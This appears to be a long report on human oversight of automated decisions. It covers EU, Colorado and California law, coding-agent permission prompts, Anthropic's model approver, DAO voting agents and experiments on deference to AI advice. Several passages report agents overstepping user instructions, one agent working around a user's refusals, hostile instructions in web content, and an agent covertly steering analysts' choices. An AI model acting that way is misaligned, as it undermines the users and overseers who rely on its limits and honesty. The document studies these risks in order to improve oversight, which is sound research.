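Article 22 regulates decisions, while the EU's AI Act also regulates how developers design the systems behind them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

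Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The article doesn't require developers to show that reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. It is less clear how the article applies to a lender that keeps its model fixed while in use but trains a replacement every year on the latest decisions. Bias could pass from one model to the next in the same way, although neither continued to learn after its release.

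None of these duties applies yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado has been more specific about what a real human decision involves. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. Its main duties apply when an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a minor factor and affects the result, for example by ranking or scoring people. The company must then give notice that it uses the system. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision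 and the system's role in it, and the person can request a human review.

The state's Attorney General adopted rules on November 19, 2026, and Staney (2026) quotes their text for recruiters in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a candidate and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer then has to show that the output did not materially influence the decision.

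To rebut the presumption, an employer can present evidence that the person who decided

- independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the system's output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct this review, and
- had the expertise in the subject to do it.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

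In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

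Business groups objected while the rules were still in draft. In August the Attorney General proposed two versions of the test, and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) thought the second would be easier for companies to satisfy. The October draft used the second version, but it presumed that a tool's output had influenced the decision whenever a reviewer had seen the output and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool, which would give employers less reason to have a person review cases at all.

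Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer has the records. A rejected candidate cannot find out how long a manager spent on her file. The incentive may also be the opposite of the one Crenshaw fears, because an employer that can document a serious review has a good chance of avoiding the law's duties.

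A more serious weakness is that most of the listed evidence describes how the manager worked, which doesn't show whether the score changed her mind. A manager who sees a score of 91 and then spends half an hour on the work samples may judge them more kindly because of the score. Having her judge a random sample of candidates without seeing their scores would provide better evidence. If she rejected a candidate whom the tool had recommended, she clearly wasn't following the tool in that case, but one such rejection is weak evidence of how she judged the other 99 candidates.

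The statute sets stricter conditions for the human review after a rejection. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the work, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the rules give a company 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and that AI may not assist in the review. The reviewer still knows that the company has already turned the person down, so the decision isn't blind. People can ask the company to correct false information about them, but they have no right to have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. Human review is therefore a candidate's main remedy under this law when a score is biased but its inputs are accurate.

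The statute requires this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules set out when a company may refuse a review. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. According to Staney, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final as of early December 2026, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

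California's new rules also take effect on January 1, 2027, but apply to fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The table compares the three tests.

| | When the rules apply | Human involvement that can take a decision outside them |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing, which can include a score that others draw strongly on | A reviewer with authority and competence considers all the relevant data |
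| California | The output substantially replaces a human decision | A reviewer can interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and can change the decision |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision | An independent review shows that the output did not materially influence the decision |

California's rules don't cover a hiring tool if a recruiter reads both its score and the résumé, understands the score, and has the power to disagree with it. Colorado law presumes that the score influenced even this recruiter until her employer produces evidence that it didn't.

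### The objection that a human can legitimize a bad system

Under all three tests, organizations benefit from adding a person. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that this incentive can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which experiments on reviewers indicate people mostly do badly. Governments then adopt algorithms they might otherwise have considered too unreliable or controversial, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

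The EDPS makes much the same criticism, though it supports well-designed oversight. It warns that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions and should not be used to deflect accountability. It borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The term compares a human operator, who may take the blame for a failure and so protect the technological system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Advisers in Polish job centers were in this position wherever managers forbade them to change the program's categories. Officially, they could override the program, so an unemployed person with a complaint would naturally have blamed the adviser.

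This is a serious problem for the accountability argument, because holding someone responsible makes sense only if she could have decided otherwise. A reviewer with two minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides often could not have. Requiring a human decision can then leave applicants worse off than open automation would. Under Article 22, for instance, a company no longer owes applicants the safeguards for automated decisions if it convinces a court that its reviewers really decide.

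Defenders of human decisions can reply that this is an argument against token review. If reviewers lack time, authority or information, the law can require employers to provide them, as Colorado's rules encourage employers to do. The law can also keep responsibility with the organization. Colorado's duties fall on the company that uses the system, and the SCHUFA ruling put them on the company that produced the score. An employee's signature doesn't transfer those duties to the employee in either case. Even if reviewers sometimes defer too much, an applicant with a broken leg is still better off with a person who might listen.

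The reply works better for appeals than for routine approvals. An appeal concerns one person, who has usually pointed out what went wrong, and the reviewer can spend an hour on it. Routine approval involves many cases in which nobody has complained. If a recruiter spends ten minutes on each of 300 applications, the review takes 50 hours, the work the company bought the tool to avoid. Staney makes this point about Colorado, where the rules call for time and independent judgment at the stage where employers have been cutting time. Some employers will probably pay for real review, while others only improve their paperwork.

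Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, recommends that regulators ask whether people and software make good decisions together. Her article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), makes this recommendation and points out that the rules often require a human decision but test only the algorithm. In a theoretical model, she and two colleagues show that hiding a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase the disparity between groups when a biased person makes the final decision. For example, an interviewer who wrongly believes group B is weaker might mark down its members' scores to compensate for an algorithm that ignores group membership. She would have less reason to do so if she knew the scores already took group membership into account.

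Green's proposal would require proof earlier than Colorado does. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. Defenders of human decisions could accept most of this. But Green would not let an agency use a tool whose human oversight nobody has tested, while they might allow it as long as a person signs off on each case.

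## The view that a model should take over routine approvals

Green wants evidence that human oversight works before a government relies on it. Coding agents allow an unusually direct test because they ask users for permission before running commands. One company has compared people's answers with a model's. Laws on human decisions mostly cover matters such as hiring and credit, so companies are largely free to hand these approvals to a model approver, which allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

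### Approval fatigue

The case for a model approver begins with Anthropic's data on Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, while a permission prompt interrupts other work to show one technical step. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

Researchers use the term approval fatigue for the loss of care that follows. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. The respondents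 were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share of careless approvals is probably higher.

People who approve an agent's actions without looking closely may still be careful elsewhere. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved, without looking closely, at least one type of action, such as going online or running a privileged command. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance.

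Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who reported none (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts.

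Even an attentive user may be unable to tell from an approval prompt whether a command is safe. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They describe an agent that asks to build a program with a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build secretly reads the user's login key. A model approver that sees only the command has the same problem, so the example counts against approving commands one at a time, whether a person or a model does it.

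### People and a model on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested the model approver in auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most prompts, on the same commands.

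| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the model approver blocked 89%. The table also shows that requiring approval from both would have blocked only six more commands than the model alone, 943 instead of 937 (89.6% instead of 89.0%). The testers would have had to answer every prompt in every session to catch those six.

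Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between testers and the model, since even the fresher testers let about 83% of the commands through. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but not enough to make them good at this task.

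The setting may have made the testers look worse than developers are at their own jobs. They worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose. An engineer whose company's customer records are at stake may read more carefully. Low stakes can't explain the decline over a session, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

The study also says nothing about false alarms. An approver that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless.

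Anthropic's data from real work also support this view, but they are weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if it were no safer.

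### How the model approver works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions in auto mode never reach the model approver. The agent can read and search files without its approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those changes. The approver checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

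The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the approver toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the approver sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

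More than 20 written rules describe what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, disabling security logs or skipping checks on shared systems. The approver must also decide whether the user authorized the action, which takes more than the action being helpful for the user's goal. For example, someone who asks the agent to clean up some old branches of a code base has not authorized it to delete a whole batch of them.

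Some actions are off limits even when the user asks for them. Anthropic designed the approver never to let the agent send private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

After an ordinary block, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, it stops instead.

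An early version of the approver quickly screened each action, leaning towards blocking, then re-evaluated only the actions it had flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, this second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that the approver missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second check could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

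If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at those rates the model would stop about eight of the dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. A wrongful block usually requires only another attempt. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would stop one or two of the dangerous actions. A reviewer who stopped nine would do better than the model, but would have to read all 10,000 requests with equal care.

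Few people will carefully review every action, but some review closely when it matters. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for a user who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that users check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who sets the rules

Using a model as the approver changes who sets the rules as well as who decides each case. Users had already given up many individual decisions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing approval for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

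Auto mode partly reverses this. While it is on, Claude Code ignores any standing approval that would let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the approver. Narrow standing approvals, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. This is probably safer, but it means a rule written by Anthropic overrides one written by the user.

A new default can change who sets the approval rules without users doing anything. From August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. People who had chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch, and anyone can turn auto mode off. But if a user ignores the notice and never opens the settings, a model handles most of their approvals under rules that Anthropic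 wrote.

Other companies' defaults also determine which actions need approval. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents. When the agents used their built-in file tools, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked before changing a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Cursor also allowed access to files outside the project without asking.

Supporters of model approvers can reply that users lose less control than it seems. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the agent effectively decided the outcome, even though a person clicked the button. A model approver takes that control mainly from the agent. Of the 1,053 commands, testers stopped only six that the model would have allowed.

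This is a good reply for dangerous commands, but developers also step in for other reasons. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A rule against irreversible deletion won't stop an agent from working for an hour on a harmless but unwanted redesign. The user can still interrupt or inspect the result, but has fewer regular pauses to notice the problem.

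### Learning permissions from past choices

Auto mode's rules are the same for everyone until a user or an organization edits them. A system can instead learn what each person permits from their past answers, using ordinary clicks as approval labels. In the permission study by Wu and colleagues, a language model received a participant's earlier decisions, along with facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy. A second program found people who had made similar decisions and used their answers to predict the participant's. When the second program was confident in its predictions, the language model received them as further examples.

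The combined system was 85.1% accurate, but a program that approved every request would have been 69% accurate, because participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. The system's mistakes were also more serious than one would expect from its overall accuracy, because it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

One solution is to let the system act only when its confidence is high. At a strict setting, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the user to answer the rest. Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of participants who were easiest to predict and 69.7% for the hardest fifth. For one participant, who readily shared data for travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping, the system was right only 49% of the time.

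Learning from other people can also spread their habits. When the predictions based on similar users were wrong, the language model still tended to follow them. If most people overshare a certain kind of data, a cautious newcomer's assistant may start out oversharing it too.

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with what people clicked, which may not be what they wanted. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that a system should not treat them as a lasting preference. One of their interviewees worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

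Suppose a user would refuse a certain kind of request whenever she read it properly, but she reads only a share *a* of them and approves the others unread. Her record then shows a refusal in a share *a* of these cases. A model that always gives her most likely answer will refuse such requests only if

*a* > 50%

If she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, *a* is 13.6%, and the model will approve every one. Her occasional refusals gave her some protection, which she loses when the model always gives her usual answer, much as Cowgill's algorithm lost the useful exceptions of a recruiter who seldom made them. Testing how often the model agrees with her would not reveal the problem, because a program that approved everything would agree with Claude Code's users 97% of the time.

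Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by learning only from the answers "always share" and "never share", which participants may have considered more carefully than a routine click. This also excluded every case in which a participant wanted to be asked again, so the reported accuracy covers only decisions that people were willing to make permanently.

Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee felt it had worked around the refusals. A recorded "no" doesn't show whether the user objected to one command or to the whole approach. Hedwig, a research system that Salerno and colleagues describe, learns from developers' feedback as well as their decisions, so it may be able to distinguish the two objections when developers explain their refusals.

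### Agents that vote for their owners

Some online organizations want agents to vote on their members' behalf. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, people who hold a digital token can vote on rules and spending, but many never do. An agent could study a member's past votes and vote the same way on new proposals. No organization appears to have piloted such an agent, although several have tried or discussed something similar.

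A working group at House of Stake, which governs part of the NEAR blockchain network, listed autonomous voting as a possible ability of an assistant that one participant was preparing to build. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes another network, UOMI, where agents already vote on behalf of token holders according to rules fixed in advance. Such a rule is a standing approval, and the agent doesn't have to learn from earlier votes.

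*DAO-AI* (2025) reports that an AI system's simulated votes matched the final results of DAO proposals about 93% of the time. Those results are group decisions, which may differ from what any particular member would have chosen. If nearly all proposals pass, a program that always votes yes would also score well.

The best-documented pilot took place in Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network. In September 2024 its members lent the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year to a pool run by a company called Event Horizon. The aim was to give people with few tokens a larger say. For the first six months, only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal.

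Event Horizon (2024) had already suggested that 500 bots voting as their owners wished might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand. It then let members create an AI agent by answering a few questions in less than two minutes. According to Event Horizon, the number of voters rose from 10 to 150 within two weeks. But each agent keeps voting indefinitely, so the increase doesn't show that more people were paying attention. The company argued that 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy would be better than 10 human voters, but the 90% was hypothetical. The company didn't report any measurement of how well its agents' votes matched their owners' wishes.

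Members could preview their agent's vote, ask for its reasons and override it. The pool cast all 7 million of its votes for whichever option won among its participants, so a bare majority of 150 agents could direct them all. A separate committee could veto the pool's vote. Event Horizon also offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it, which would have made the experiment safer because the agents' votes would rarely have affected the outcome.

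Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* later proposed models trained to reproduce the voting patterns and reasoning of leading delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders. These models would have helped members draft and test proposals, and would have preserved the judgment of delegates who left. The company expected a varied group of models to cancel out individual blind spots. That could work for blind spots that differ between delegates, but not for biases they share. The feature was only a request at that stage, and the agents in use still relied on members' stated preferences.

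The switch to agents also raised the question of who had authorized it. L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original plan, pointed out that members had voted to help more people take part, and that the plan had not included AI voting. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked members whether to keep the 7 million tokens in the pool, cut them to 100,000, or end the arrangement.

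Event Horizon supported holding the vote. Its community backed the cut by 189 votes to 25, with 3 for ending the arrangement, according to a post in the proposal's discussion thread. Since Event Horizon had by then routed its voting through the agents, the agents presumably cast most of these votes. One delegate disliked the move to AI voting but still wanted to leave all 7 million tokens in the pool because the DAO was struggling to reach its quorum.

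## How people decide after seeing a model's recommendation

Members of the Arbitrum pool could override their agents' votes, just as many loan officers and hiring managers can override a score. This power protects people only if reviewers use it when the recommendation is wrong. Supporters of human review assume that a reviewer's approval is a second, independent opinion. Several experiments have tested that assumption by controlling the advice people receive and measuring how much it changes their decisions.

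### Résumé screening with racially biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. In each remaining round, the participant had therefore picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

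Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one recommended only white or only non-white candidates. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often real language models favored white candidates when ranking résumés, then either copied those rates or reversed them.

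| Advice | Mostly white choices, high-status jobs | Mostly white choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favors white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favors non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. When the advice was completely one-sided, they followed it in 85–91% of rounds. When it was moderately biased, they closely reproduced the bias. For high-status jobs, this advice favored white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. A model that learned a prejudice from one group of approvers could therefore pass it on to reviewers who didn't have it.

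Having a low opinion of the advice only partly protected people from its influence. Wilson and colleagues found that even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the advice favored only non-white candidates than when they had no advice. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the main results.

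Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first chose against the stereotype up to 13% more often, for example by picking Black candidates for high-status jobs. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seemed to change which candidates people preferred for which jobs, and the study found no clear evidence that it made them less likely to follow biased advice.

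The experiment made it easy to defer to the model. Participants saw completely one-sided advice only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern, and following it never meant choosing a worse candidate. But real recruiters often have the same difficulty noticing a pattern. If everyone on a shortlist is qualified, the discrimination shows up only when someone compares many shortlists.

### Experts and a coin flip

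Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They estimated how much an advisory program helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the program.

The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. According to Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's paper on the trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favor. The analysts didn't know this. The agent also had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

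The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched a coin flip 50% of the time, so the usual formula for an authority shift gives

50% disagreement when blind − 14% disagreement after advice = 36%

This understates the agent's control, because it counts only the choices that the advice changed. In about as many other cases, the analyst would have picked the agent's option without advice, but would have switched if the coin had landed the other way. The agent's random preference therefore determined about 72% of the choices (86% − 14%). The same calculation gives 81% (90% − 9%) for high-status jobs in the résumé experiment.

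The agent often changed analysts' minds even when they had already taken a side. These analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favored the other option than when it agreed with them.

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Much of the agent's influence on the result probably came through the choice of methods, before the analysts reached the question they had been hired to answer, so reserving the final decision for a person would not have prevented it.

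When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A person who finds an argument convincing may reasonably regard the conclusion as her own, so the analysts weren't necessarily being evasive. But the omission is a problem for an auditor who relies on written reasons to establish that a decision was independent.

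The trial doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible. It also doesn't show that they would have resisted a persuasive human colleague. The sample was small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But a 72-percentage-point effect is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

### A wrong grade that teachers could see

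In both experiments, people had no strong reason to prefer one option, so they may have used the advice only to break a tie. An experiment with Greek schoolteachers ruled out that explanation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 teachers one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist next to it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect.

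Some teachers graded work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. The others graded work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then asked what grade the work deserved.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's label | Average distance from the fair grade, algorithm's label |
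|---|---|---|
| 5, fair grade 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5, fair grade 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points off. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label increased the remaining error on harsh grades by 0.3 points, or 22%. Teachers let harsh grades stand more often when they thought an algorithm had given them. The label made no clear difference on lenient grades.

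The label on the proposed grade mattered less than seeing a proposed grade at all. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh grade, they removed only about half of the error on average, though the checklist showed them the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Some apparent automation bias may be a more general reluctance to depart from a first answer.

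Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the algorithm's harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and the teachers rated the algorithm as less competent than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The grades also affected no real student, and a teacher who knew the child might have taken more care.

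The errors don't cancel out. A student whose work deserves an 8 loses more when the harsh grade comes from an algorithm, and the way teachers treat lenient grades doesn't make up for that loss. If an automated grader is too harsh on one group of students, this kind of review would leave much of the unfairness in place.

### When checking is not worth the effort

Reviewers also decide how closely to examine a recommendation. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better advice can lead to worse decisions because it gives people less reason to check it.

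In a simplified version of his theory, a recruiter earns one point for each correct decision. She can follow the tool's advice or study the file, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 points. If the advice is right 75% of the time, following it earns an average of 0.75 points and studying the file earns 0.8, so she studies every file and makes no mistakes. If a better tool is right 85% of the time, following it earns 0.85, so she stops studying the files and her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. She gains an average of 0.05 points per decision, but the company is worse off because more of her decisions are wrong.

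Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skill, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. The recruiters had to judge mathematical ability alone and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to receive either no advice or advice of a stated quality. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback. The main results cover the last 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The recruiters' figures in the table combine the average for recruiters without advice and the estimated effect of each tool.

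| Advice | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Recruiters followed the advice | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – | 20 |
| Lower quality | 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| Higher quality | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool clearly gave applications more attention, spending about 50% longer on each one than those with the 85% tool. The effect on accuracy is much less certain, since a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The weaker tool had a larger advantage on a ten-point scale that also took recruiters' confidence into account, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. Taken together, recruiters who had a tool still did better than those who had none.

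The table also supports the conclusion that recruiters lost accuracy by rejecting the tools' advice, which gets less attention than the conclusion in the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate if they had followed it every time. Those with the almost perfect tool rejected its advice in about 15% of cases and were nearly always wrong to do so. Experienced recruiters gained less from the almost perfect tool than inexperienced ones did, because they were more willing to trust their own judgment.

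A company with the 85% tool and this exact task should therefore have let the tool decide. Using a worse tool to keep recruiters alert would have produced about 75% accuracy and taken more time. But the task left out the main reasons for wanting a recruiter, such as a fact missing from the file or a candidate's objection. The theory also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own.

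### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Organizations often design systems so that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool, which helps officials identify and prioritize immigration cases, reportedly lets an official accept a recommendation with a click but requires a written reason for rejecting it. Officials with long queues therefore have an incentive to accept recommendations to save time, whatever the merits of each case.

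*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance with 2,784 online workers. The workers were shown tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the right value. The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

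Workers who had to supply the right value let more wrong figures through, as the researchers expected, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly offset each other. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

Making rejection take more work can reduce errors if reviewers tend to reject too much. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who can reject with a click stops 30 of the wrong ones but also rejects 48 of the 950 right ones, so her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 68. If she has to write a reason for each rejection, she stops only 20 wrong ones but rejects only 19 right ones, and the number of errors falls to 49.

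This count treats all errors as equal, which is often wrong. If the tool recommends action against a migrant, the reviewer in the example wrongly rejects its advice 29 fewer times but lets ten more people face wrongful action. Whether that is better overall depends on what each kind of error does to the person concerned. A designer who adds a text box to one button in effect decides this for every case, and so exercises rule-level authority, even if nobody thought of the text box as a rule.

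Requiring officials to give a written reason when they reject a model's advice lets managers check for improper grounds. But accepting bad advice can also be improper, and an official who accepts with a single click leaves no explanation to check. The requirement also makes the record of approvals less informative, because an official may have accepted the advice only for lack of time to write a reason.

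### When people defer and when they resist

People seem to catch mistakes that are visible on the page more often than mistakes that require an understanding of the rules. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in their instructions. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and they also had to understand what a command would do to see the danger.

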